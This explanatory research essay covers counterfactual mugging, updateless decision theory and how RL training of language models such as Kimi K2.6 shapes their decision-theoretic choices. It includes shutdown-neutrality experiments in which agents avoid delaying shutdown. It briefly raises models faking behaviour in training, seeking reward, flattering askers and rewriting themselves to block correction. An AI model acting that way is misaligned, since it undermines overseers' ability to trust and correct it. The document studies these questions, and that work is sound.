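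With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that collects everything available earns 1 in the first mini-episode. In the second, it earns 0.9^(−1/2) ≈ 1.054 if it changes length and 0.9^(1/2) ≈ 0.949 if it repeats the first length. Alternating therefore earns 2.054 in total, randomising 2.001 on average and repeating 1.949. These figures differ from those in the simplified case, but the ranking is the same. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, the best policy under their reward chooses all lengths equally often and collects the most valuable coins available for each.

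The experiments used small grids containing coins, walls and a button that delayed shutdown. In the main example, a mini-episode lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. The best coin the agent could reach was worth 2 in a four-step mini-episode and 3 in an eight-step one. At each step, the agent observed its position and whether each coin and the button were still there, but it received no count of mini-episodes and no record of earlier choices.

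Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with this reward and ten with a default reward equal to the value of the coins they collected. Both groups used a simple sampled-action policy gradient for 131,072 mini-episodes, grouped into meta-episodes of 64. They measured *neutrality* as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 if it chooses both lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. They measured *usefulness* as the average fraction of the available coin value that the agent collected, given the length it had chosen.

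| Reward in training | Neutrality | Usefulness | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.199 | 0.936 | Presses the button almost every time and takes the coin worth 3 |
| Reduced for repeated lengths | 0.9945 | 0.900 | Presses it about half the time and takes the best coin for each length |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing the same length about 97% of the time. The agents trained with the new reward chose between lengths almost as randomly as possible. They collected a slightly smaller share of the available coins than the default agents, but learned to collect them about as quickly.

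The ordinary policy gradient is enough here because the agent makes every choice that affects the reward, and the software records them all. The learner doesn't need to credit a choice with its effects on later mini-episodes. In the simplified case, if the policy chooses long more than half the time, the second mini-episode gives less reward on average for long than for short. A learner that credits each choice only with the reward from its own mini-episode therefore also moves the probability of choosing long towards one half. Its average update is half the full gradient.

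In the mugging, the action term and the full gradient have opposite signs, so success with mini-episodes doesn't suggest that the same algorithm would learn to pay Omega. The experiment also had no predictor and no observation that ruled out part of the prior. It supports only the narrower claim that training can produce the randomising policy that is best for an agent that can't tell its mini-episodes apart.

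Thornley and colleagues also tested the case where designers don't know the right value of m. In another grid, they stopped dividing by m and gave the two lengths coins of different value, one fixed at 1 and the other ranging from 0.01 to 100. With λ at 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 whenever the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. For larger differences, they suggest lowering λ, which penalizes repetition more.

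## Mathematical facts as coins, and the choice of a prior

Omega can use a mathematical fact instead of a coin toss. Nesov described this version in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a follow-up to his original post. Omega says it has just worked out that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8, and it asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would hand over $100 on an even digit. Such a fact is called a *logical coin*, and here an even digit corresponds to tails and an odd digit to heads.

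Someone who hasn't computed the digit can be as unsure of it as of a coin toss. But an odd digit could never have been even, so it isn't obvious what Omega should simulate to determine how the agent would have responded to an even one. In training, the programmer who writes Omega has to decide what it simulates.

### One digit or many

If every training episode uses the 10,000th digit of pi, the logical coin always lands tails and the policy learns to refuse. If every episode uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, the policy learns a disposition to pay and collects $10,000 each time. This happens whether or not the policy can compute pi, because the rewards alone push it towards the response that earns more for that digit.

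Suppose the simulator draws a number n between 1 and 1,000,000 for each episode, and Omega uses the nth digit. About half of these digits are odd. A policy that knows nothing about the digits must treat all the requests alike, so its average return is about 4,950p and it learns to pay. The digits were fixed long before training began, but the choice of digit varies between episodes, so each episode has a fresh coin. Nesov wrote of agents in general that if the index of the digit is a random variable, Omega's choice of index is a perfect analogy with a coin toss.

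The weight on heads then depends on how the designers choose the questions. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* points out that the odds of a logical coin depend on which questions Omega might have picked. For example, if Omega uses the first digit of a large tower of exponents, that digit follows Benford's law, so it is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time. It is odd about 61% of the time, and a policy that always pays averages about $6,050.

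A commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested how to get a fair coin from a single digit. Omega tosses an ordinary coin to decide whether to test for an odd digit or an even one. This makes the outcome vary in training even though the digit never does. But the request must not reveal which test Omega chose. Otherwise one wording appears only in real requests and the other only in Omega's simulations, and the policy can learn from its rewards to pay on one and refuse on the other, in effect memorising the digit without doing any mathematics. It could also memorise a short list of digits this way.

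### When the policy can compute the digits

The calculation in this subsection is derived here, not taken from a published result, and it depends on how the programmer implements Omega. Suppose that when the nth digit is odd, Omega predicts by sending the policy the request it would have sent if the digit were even. This request includes the false claim that the digit is even. When the digit is even, the policy receives the same request from the real Omega, and the claim is true.

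The false claim works like the missing date on a simulated request. If half the digits are odd, and the policy pays with probability s on false claims and r on true ones, the average return is again

5,000s − 50r.

A policy that can't check the claim earns the most by paying every time, averaging $4,950. A policy that can compute the digit can pay on false claims and refuse on true ones, averaging $5,000.

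The better policy collects every prize and never pays. The episodes, digits and rewards are unchanged, so more computing power can stop the agent from actually paying even when the episode boundary stays the same. The policy is still the best one ex ante. A causal agent that could check the digit would behave the same way, since a false claim about the digit would reveal that it was inside Omega's prediction.

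The change can be gradual. If the policy can compute a share c of the digits, and knows which ones, its best average is 4,950 + 50c. With 20% of the digits it earns $4,960 and refuses a fifth of real requests. A policy whose calculations are unreliable should keep paying for longer. Suppose its calculation is right with probability a, whether the claim is true or false. When the claim appears true, paying adds

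5,000(1 − a) − 50a

to the average return, which is positive as long as a is below 100/101, or about 99%. At 95% accuracy the policy should still pay every time, because the 5% of simulations that it mistakes for real requests are worth more than the money it would save. Even perfect accuracy raises the average return by only $50, about 1%, so training may be slow to find the improvement.

Other ways of implementing Omega remove this advantage.

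| What Omega does when the digit is odd | Best policy that can compute digits | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the policy a false claim about that digit | Pay on false claims, refuse on true ones | $5,000 |
| Sends a true claim about another digit, which is even | Always pay | $4,950 |
| Alters the policy's own calculation so that the digit comes out even | Pay whenever the calculation gives an even digit | $4,950 |

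Nesov meant the last of these. He imagined an agent whose program calls a procedure to compute the digit, and an Omega that replaces the result with the opposite answer before running the rest of the program. This is easy if a single line of the program computes the digit. Nesov acknowledged that obfuscated code might hide the calculation, and he hoped to locate it from the meaning of the problem. A trained network poses this difficulty in practice, because its designers may not know which weights compute the digit.

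There is an objective fact about what an agent would do if told that the 10,001st digit of pi is even, because one can run the agent on that input. A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* argued that there is no objective fact about what the agent would do if the digit actually were even, so Omega's answer depends on arbitrary details of Omega's code. Another commenter, under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, thought the problem well defined only if the agent doesn't verify the digit, since then Omega can lie. Verification changes which response is best, but a simulator can run the policy on a false claim either way, so training always produces a definite return.

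Another proposal under the same post was for Omega to compare the proofs of two statements, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and act on whichever statement had the shorter proof. If the digit is odd, both are true in ordinary logic because their first half is false. One reader objected that there might be a very short proof that the digit is odd, which would yield both statements at once, and that the agent shouldn't lose the prize for that.

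### Universal inductors and altered arithmetic

An agent can reach the $5,000 result without training if it is good enough at predicting mathematics. A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements through a simulated market, in which programs called traders bet on which statements are true. Its probabilities improve the longer it runs. A *universal inductor* is a variant that receives no theorems while it runs and incorporates them afterwards using ordinary conditional probability.

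Suppose a universal inductor has run for a very long time and then conditions on a long initial stretch of the digits of pi. It may give a high probability to the true value of a much later digit. If that digit is odd, the agent adopts a policy of paying on even digits, because the policy costs almost nothing in expectation and wins Omega's prize. If the digit is even, the prize belongs to an impossible world, so the same policy looks like a loss and the agent refuses to pay.

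This raises doubt about whether a capable agent should ever pay on a logical coin. But the argument assumes that the inductor can predict the digit when it chooses its policy. If the digit is too far along to compute by then, the inductor can predict it no better than anyone else, and paying looks better than refusing.

Omega could try to deceive the inductor by altering its arithmetic, but traders may compute pi by countless methods, some of them disguised, and Omega might alter only the ones it recognises. Two inductors could make the same choices in every real situation, yet Omega's changes could affect most of the traders in one and miss most of those in the other. When Omega simulates an even digit, the first inductor would be deceived and refuse to pay, while the second would still believe the digit is odd and be willing to pay. Only the second would get the prize. On this view, the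 mugging is unfair because Omega rewards the method of calculation rather than the choice. A network that computes a digit in two separate ways would present the same problem, since it could compare the results and detect that Omega had altered one of them.

Omega doesn't need to lie or alter anything if it predicts early enough. Suppose that before anyone can compute the digit, Omega estimates the probability r that the agent will pay if the digit is even. Everyone later computes the digit. If it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 times its estimate, and if it is even, Omega asks for $100. If the estimate is accurate, the average return is 5,000r − 50r, so the best policy is to pay, even though the agent knows the digit when it responds. Computing power stops the agent from paying when Omega really asks only if it helps the policy distinguish Omega's test from a real request.

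### How early a state of belief to use

In updateless theories, the counterpart of the designer's choice of episode is how much mathematics the agent may know when it selects its policy. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concludes that an agent that stays consistent with its earlier self seems forced to keep an unchanging "logical prior". It would have to go on paying even when the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the same agent should calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet on it.

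Training can produce both kinds of behaviour in one policy. Suppose half the episodes are muggings in which Omega tests the policy with a true claim about another digit, and the other half offer $100 for correctly naming a digit's parity. A policy that can compute digits earns $100 on each bet, against an average of $50 for guessing, and it also does best by paying in the muggings. The return from a bet doesn't depend on what the policy would do with a different digit, so the policy loses nothing by using the answer. The designers don't need to specify which facts the policy should ignore.

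Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed a method for agents that reason with a logical inductor. He called it policy selection, a term Soares and Fallenstein had already used for choosing whole policies. The agent runs the inductor for a small number of steps, f(n), and uses the resulting probabilities to select a policy. It then continues running the inductor to n steps and gives the later probabilities to the policy as input. If f(n) = log n, one of Demski's examples, an agent with time for a million steps selects its policy after about 14.

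If the digit is too hard to compute in f(n) steps, paying has the higher expected value at the time of selection, so the agent pays, even if it knows by step n that the digit is even. If f(n) steps are enough to compute the digit, the agent refuses. A slower-growing f makes the agent pay on more digits, but it also takes longer to arrive at sensible policies because its early beliefs are poor. Demski called the method a "dirty trick" and said it gives no guidance on how to choose f.

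In the comments, Richard Ngo asked whether an even earlier state of the inductor could decide how to use the state at f(n). Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, replied that extra stages protect the agent from learning too much but give more influence to a selector that knows very little. They would still leave open how fast f should grow. Demski thought errors in either direction could be serious. An agent that ignores too much may give up control to beings that don't exist, and one that takes too much into account may miss chances to cooperate.

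Choosing f resembles choosing an episode, since each choice determines which outcomes count when the agent's policy is selected, but the two differ when only a single digit is involved. Demski's agent pays on the 10,000th digit of pi if it selects its policy early enough, because the digit might still be odd as far as it knows. An agent trained only on that digit refuses to pay, because the digit is even in every episode, however long or short. To change this, the designers have to include other digits. Training does have the advantage that a simulator measures what each policy earns, whereas an early inductor has to guess.

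Demski later combined the two approaches in the discussion under Finnveden's post. He considered a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is much slower than the agent. The agent has time to work out the prediction and then has an incentive to take both boxes, although it would have earned more by predictably taking one. Demski suggested that the agent spend the first part of its thinking time training itself on smaller, randomly drawn problems, treating each as a separate episode and trying only to maximise its score in that episode. It could then discover that in some problems it does better to decide early, while the slow predictor can still follow its reasoning. If it discovered this too late, its best option would probably be to take both boxes.

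Kosoy doubted that a problem with such a weak predictor was fair, but she sketched a solution. An agent that meets the predictor repeatedly could learn that if it avoids calculations that take a lot of compute and takes one box, the predictor fills that box.

An agent that trains itself in Demski's way also chooses its own training distribution, and with it a prior. Demski didn't apply the idea to the mugging, but it might work there too. To prepare for a request about the trillionth digit of pi, the agent could practise on muggings that use the first thousand digits. About half of those digits are odd, so the agent would learn to treat the trillionth digit like a coin flip. The agent must also be unable to check the practice digits. If it can compute them as it practises, and its practice Omega makes false claims, it will learn to refuse when the claims are true. To prepare for a digit it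 can't check, it would therefore have to limit its own computing power during practice.

### Whether an agent should revise its prior

The choice of an early state matters less if the agent can correct a poor one later. Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that such corrections have a drawback. An agent that lets its actions depend on new information can respond better to the world it is in, but it may lose the benefit of coordinating with what it would have done in other cases. It would keep that benefit by fixing its prior early, but it would also keep any mistakes in that prior.

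Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent has no need to avoid information, since its policy can respond to each discovery in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but pointed out that the prior still determines which discoveries the policy responds to, and how. He thought no rule could settle this for every agent regardless of its beliefs. He worried mainly about agents that meet each other. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both start with a prior on which the other will probably swerve, both may commit to driving straight before they learn better, and crash. Soto expected updateless agents in complex environments to do worse on average for reasons like this.

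One of Soto's readers suggested that an agent update on its own calculations but not on its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but it would lose money if logical muggings were common. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and he wasn't confident that other agents would adopt the same rule. A trained policy may come close to this behaviour anyway. Suppose Omega tests the policy with false claims about digits and with requests about physical coins that the policy can't distinguish from real requests. The best policy then pays on the coins and refuses to pay on the digits it can compute.

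Demski published his defence of an open-minded version of updatelessness six months after Soto's post. Besides the worry about imaginary gods, he gave an example in which Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. A standard updateless agent pays every week forever, because the trade looks as good from its original prior the hundredth time as the first. Demski suspected that many readers would begin to doubt this as they imagined paying week after week. He considered a rule under which the agent chooses at time t as though its prior were its state of belief at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Each observation eventually enters the prior, so the agent pays for a while and then stops.

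He also gave a toy calculation based on bargaining between the two sides of the coin. Omega visits five times, and the agent starts with $500. If the agent pays k times, it ends with 500 − 100k on tails and 500 + 10,000k on heads. An agent that maximises the average of the two amounts pays all five times, while one that maximises their product, as in John Nash's standard model of bargaining, pays twice.

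| Payments | Money on tails | Money on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 million |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4.2 million |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6.1 million |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The usual objection is that an agent that expects to revise its prior has a reason to rewrite itself to prevent the revision. Demski answered that nobody had proved that a fully updateless agent would leave itself unchanged either. He also argued that people don't know exactly which prior they endorse. If they gave an AI system two candidate priors and it could find out which was right, they would want it to use that one. Soto thought that open-mindedness left the basic trade-off in place and was mainly useful for finding partial commitments that look safe. A commenter defending the approach replied that if an agent knows of a specific way that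 staying open-minded could hurt it, open-mindedness can itself give the agent a reason to stop.

Neither Soto nor Demski discusses a prior fixed by training data in these exchanges, but their arguments extend to one. By Soto's reasoning, the training distribution would be a bet that the designers place before they know what the agent will face. For example, an agent trained on balanced tosses would keep losing money on a real coin that rarely lands heads, however many tosses it saw. Soto has also argued that no general formula can pick the right prior, so he would probably advise designers to study the environment where they plan to use the agent.

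On Demski's view, the designers should treat the distribution as provisional and retrain the agent when they learn that it was wrong. Evidence that the coin is biased is a reason to change the share of heads, but one toss landing tails is not, at least not straight away. The designers could confuse the two if they retrain the agent on records from deployment. If the records contain only episodes in which the agent had to act, they contain only tails, and the retrained agent will refuse even if the coin is fair.

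Designers can also train the policy to revise its estimate of the coin's bias. Suppose half the training episodes use a fair coin and half use one that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the agent sees 1,000 earlier tosses of the same coin before Omega arrives. If Omega includes this history when it consults the policy, the best policy pays when the history looks fair and refuses when it doesn't. It averages about $2,475, compared with about $2,450 for always paying. This policy still gives weight to heads after a fair coin lands tails, and it can revise its estimate only between the two kinds of coin that the designers included.

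## Whether the learned response extends beyond training

The argument's fourth premise is that an agent responds after training as it learned to respond in training. Average return constrains a policy's response to an observation only if that response affects reward in some training episode. If a request never occurs in training and Omega never consults the policy about it, changing the response to that request doesn't change the average return. If the policy is a table, the entry for that request keeps its initial value. In a neural network, the same weights produce every response, so training on familiar requests also changes the responses to unfamiliar ones, in ways that average return doesn't constrain.

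### Three policies that training cannot separate

Suppose an agent trains only on fresh fair coins. Omega always says that it has just tossed a new coin and that heads had a 50% chance. At least three policies pay in all of these episodes:

- The *unconditional policy* pays whenever Omega asks.
- The *odds-based policy* pays if the stated odds made paying worthwhile before the toss.
- The *fresh-coin policy* pays only if the coin appears to be drawn afresh for each episode.

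Each averages $4,950, so the returns give a learning algorithm no basis for favouring one of them. They lead to different behaviour once the agent receives requests that were not in training.

| Request in use | Unconditional | Odds-based | Fresh-coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coin, 50% chance of heads | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Coin tossed once, long ago, with a 50% chance of heads | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
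| New coin, 0.5% chance of heads | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| Coin tossed once, long ago, with a 0.5% chance of heads | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

A 0.5% chance of heads is below the threshold of 1 in 101. An agent trained on an old coin that had landed tails would have learned to refuse. An agent trained on fresh coins has learned nothing specific about this case, so its response depends on which of the three policies it has.

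Only the odds-based policy takes its prior from what Omega says about the coin. An agent with this policy is updateless in roughly Dai's sense, and it can apply the same rule to a new coin. The fresh-coin policy extends the way coins are treated in training, but the agent needs a cue to identify fresh coins, and that cue may be wrong. If the agent has learned to look for a recent toss, it will refuse to pay when Omega uses a list of tosses from 1950, taking the next line for each game, although paying would gain it an average of $4,950 per game.

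Reinforcement learning has a well-known case of the same ambiguity. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a video game agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

Designers can separate the policies by widening the training distribution. Suppose half the episodes use fresh fair coins and half use fresh coins with a 0.5% chance of heads, and Omega states the odds. The odds-based policy then averages about $2,475 per episode and the other two about $2,450. Suppose instead that the second half uses an old coin that always lands tails, which Omega describes as having been fair. The fresh-coin policy then averages $2,475 and the other two $2,425. Each addition determines how the agent responds to one kind of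 request, but the designers have to think of that kind in advance.

When several policies earn the same return, the returns don't determine which one a language model would learn. There is some evidence, though, that language models respond to stated numbers without any training on them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. Six of the models, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

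The other three were less orderly. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity and never at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. A model that does this might well follow the odds Omega states, even if the coin's actual odds are different.

### Muggings the agent has never faced

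An agent may also meet Omega after training that contained no muggings. Demski has argued that an agent can learn enough about the world to be confident it is in a counterfactual mugging without having faced one. For example, it might have seen other agents play, or heard about Omega from someone it had reason to trust.

The opposing view is that an agent can't learn from a case that occurs only once. Demski accepts this for an agent with no relevant experience. Refusing would be reasonable for such an agent, but so would anything else, because it hasn't yet learned how to choose. He doubts that any real agent is in this position, since something must have built, evolved or trained it. It will handle a new problem by generalising from similar ones, and he expects it to behave much as it would if the problem had been repeated.

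The person Demski was arguing with wanted to set learning aside and ask what one should do about a single request. For a trained agent, the more pressing question is what it *will* do. In Demski's account, that depends on which of its past problems the agent treats as similar.

Suppose training has taught an agent in Alice's position to retaliate against thieves, because the policy of retaliating deters most thefts. The agent may have learned a broad rule, such as acting on whatever disposition it would have been best to have. Under that rule, it would also pay Omega. Or it may have learned only to punish theft, in which case its response to Omega could be almost anything. Both rules receive the same reward in training, so this is a wider version of the ambiguity among the three policies.

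The agent's motive could narrow the ways its learned response might extend beyond training. Mallen argues in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that a model that has come to seek reward on its current episode will probably follow causal decision theory in new situations too. If it gave up some of that reward to benefit a copy in another episode, training would remove that tendency. It also has no reason to hide a different decision theory until training ends, because it cares only about the current episode.

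Mallen doesn't think causal behaviour in training always carries over. A model could be faking it, or could have learned some other habit that happened to earn reward. He also warns that a reward-seeker might endorse evidential decision theory in a philosophy discussion if it expected reward for doing so.

In the counterfactual mugging, selecting whole policies by their reward over fresh, fair coin flips would eliminate a reward-seeker that refuses to pay on tails. An algorithm that learns from sampled actions would favour that reward-seeker if it doesn't record the actions taken in Omega's simulations. Mallen's prediction is therefore most plausible for agents trained by algorithms that omit the policy's effect on reward through Omega's predictions.

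One reader objected that designers partly build in a decision theory when they choose how to share out reward, because rewarding each copy for how well the others do produces a policy that cooperates. The reply was that pooling the reward changes the incentives but not the decision theory, since a causal reward-seeker would also cooperate under those incentives.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against its own copies

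*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an August 2026 experiment on whether this kind of training affects a model's views outside the training problems. The model was Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI. In each game, the model and a copy with the same weights and prompt choose independently whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates loses 1 point, and the other player gains 2. Two cooperators therefore score 1 each, and two defectors score 0. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator scores −1 and the defector scores 2.

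If the policy cooperates with probability p, it gives up p points on average and receives 2p from its copy. Its average score is therefore p, so the best policy always cooperates. But the two terms of the gradient have opposite signs, as in the mugging. The model's own choice contributes −1 and its copy's response contributes +2. A sampled-action learner that credits each player's choice only with that player's score follows only the −1 term.

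The researchers generated 16 responses to each prompt. They graded each response by the average score that its choice would earn against the other 15, and then reinforced it by the difference between its grade and the group's average. Suppose 12 responses cooperate and four defect:

| Choice | Opponents in the group | Grade | Difference from the group average of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 11 cooperators, 4 defectors | 0.47 | −0.28 |
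| Defect | 12 cooperators, 3 defectors | 1.60 | +0.85 |

With these payoffs, a defector's grade exceeds a cooperator's by 17/15 (about 1.13), however the group splits. When all 16 responses make the same choice, every grade equals the average and the weights don't change. Training therefore doesn't reinforce cooperation when all 16 cooperate, even though each scores 1 and would score 0 if all defected.

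The players learn to defect because of whose score counts towards a choice. Subtracting the group average isn't the cause, since defectors outscore cooperators even before the subtraction. If the researchers had rewarded each player with the pair's total, cooperating would have added 1 point whatever the copy did, and the same learning rule would have taught cooperation. In the mugging, recording Omega's simulations likewise changes what gets credit.

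Training used 32 prompts and converged after 70 steps, or 35,840 responses. Each prompt put the dilemma in an ordinary setting. In one, two market stalls sell the same goods, and each vendor must decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. In a response from the first step, Kimi noted that slashing the price was the dominant choice, went back and forth at length about whether its copy would reach the same conclusion, and finally held the price.

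Some of the prompts raised the defector's payoff from 2 to 10. If the other payoffs stayed the same, the average score in those games is 9p − 8p², where p is the probability of cooperating. The best policy cooperates nine times in 16 and averages about 2.5, while always defecting still scores 0. As training went on and defectors increasingly met other defectors, the average score fell.

The model's opinions changed along with its choices. The researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, without mentioning copies or prices, and it named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as it had before training.

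### The decision-theory benchmark

The researchers also used DTBench, a benchmark that Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors introduced in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it contains 537 multiple-choice questions about problems in which an agent's decision is evidence of what similar agents do. 407 of them test capability and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Each answer to an attitude question counts as agreeing with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither.

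After training, 24 of Kimi's answers had moved from evidential-only to causal-only, and two had moved the other way. One more had moved from neither to causal-only. If moves in the two directions were equally likely and independent, a split of at least 24 to 2 in favour of causal decision theory would occur about five times in a million. The change reached well beyond the game the model had trained on, since only three of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Of the rest, seven involved a predictor, eight involved several parties, three were stag hunts (games in which cooperating pays only if the others cooperate too), and three were abstract.

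But the learned response did not extend to every question. The trained model said "yes" 18 times in 20 when asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, up from 0 in 20 before training. When asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it still never said "yes" in 20 tries. In its reasoning on that question, it tended to end up agreeing with most of LessWrong that cooperation is rational. Since a change of wording was enough to remove the learned response, an agent that learned to pay Omega under one description might refuse under another.

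Other models mostly reject causal decision theory when asked. In the same post, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI each chose *functional decision theory* in 100 out of 100 samples. Under this theory, which is related to Dai's, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, from its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably. A poll in *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* found that every major model took one box in Newcomb's problem, though its author warned that the poll wasn't rigorous.

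These answers seem to conflict with the theory that standard reinforcement learning favours causal choices. One of DTBench's developers thought the explanation was that AI companies don't yet do much of the relevant multi-agent training. Another commenter suspected that the models tell people what they want to hear, since anyone who asks about functional decision theory probably likes it. In either case, a stated preference is weak evidence of what a model would do with $100 at stake.

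The Kimi experiment is only indirect evidence for the claim about episode boundaries. It supports the prediction that a learner can move away from the policy with the highest average return, and it shows that the resulting attitudes can spread to new problems. But a prisoner's dilemma against a copy includes no observation that rules out one of the outcomes, so an updateful evidential agent and an updateless agent may both cooperate. The experiment also didn't vary where an episode began or ended, and it had no coin to fix or redraw. DTBench doesn't measure updatelessness either, although its developers would like to add it.

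The scale from evidential to causal can also be misleading. An evidential agent that knew its exact probability p of cooperating would learn nothing about its copy from its own choice, so it would defect. An updateless agent would still cooperate, because the average score is p. A shift towards defection could therefore occur because a model estimates its own probability of cooperating more accurately, without becoming any more causal.

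The researchers chose a set-up that would make the effect easy to observe, and they expect the pressure to be weaker and noisier in more general training with several agents. They also think developers might easily override it by training directly for the attitudes they want.

### A test with fresh and fixed coins

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained an agent on counterfactual muggings. Aryal and colleagues came closest with their work on Newcomb's problem, but their setup left the agent nothing to learn. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposed a version of the mugging for language models, as a prompt rather than a training problem. The tester would tell a model that gradient descent will select only models that give a low-utility answer to a particular question, then see how the model answers it.

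A commenter on the Kimi post suggested training on Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if the traveller will pay on reaching town. An evidential agent doesn't pay once it is safe, because paying is no longer evidence that it will survive. The commenter expected evolution strategies, a form of evolutionary search, to produce an agent that pays anyway. This would test updatelessness, but whether the traveller reaches town depends on its policy for paying, not on a coin that designers could fix or draw afresh.

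A direct test would be to train a language model on the mugging itself, with a sampled-action policy gradient and an Omega that runs the current policy on heads. The experimenters would vary whether the coin is fresh or fixed, and whether the software records Omega's simulations as actions. The numbers below are the average updates to the probability of paying.

| Coin in training | Simulations recorded | Simulations not recorded |
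|---|---|---|
| Fresh, half heads | +4,950: learns to pay | −50: learns to refuse |
| Fixed at tails | −100: learns to refuse | −100: learns to refuse |
| Fixed at heads | +10,000: learns to pay | 0: stays as it started |

Recording makes no difference when the coin is fixed at tails, because Omega never runs a simulation. For comparison, the experimenters could train a second group of agents by scoring whole policies. These agents should behave as in the column for recorded simulations, whether or not the software records anything. If the second group followed the pattern and the first didn't, the failure would probably come from how the gradient learner assigns credit.

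The starting model should pay some of the time, or there would be no payments to reinforce. For a similar reason, the researchers who trained Kimi chose prompts on which it cooperated at different rates. A model that already favours functional decision theory might also pay because of what it has read, so the experimenters would need to measure how much training changes its behaviour. The coin fixed at tails is the most useful check, because a model that still paid there after long training would not be using the prior that training is supposed to supply.

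Several details could spoil the result. Simulated and real requests would need identical wording, or the model could learn to pay only in simulations. With a fresh coin, the update towards refusing is 99 times smaller than the update towards paying, so a short run without recording might show almost no change. Some versions of group-relative grading divide each grade by the spread of grades in the group. If every response in a group shared one toss, dividing would make the $10,000 prize count no more than the $100 loss, and with a fair coin the two updates would cancel. The Kimi experiment only subtracted the average, and the test should do the same.

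The experimenters could then give the agents that had learned to pay on fresh coins requests with old coins and requests with 0.5% odds, to see which of the three policies they had acquired. They could add a request in which Omega says, truthfully, that it has read the agent's weights and runs no simulations. An agent that had paid only because it might be inside a simulation would refuse. The training returns don't predict any of these responses, so the experimenters would have to repeat the test with several models and starting points to learn whether one policy is more common.
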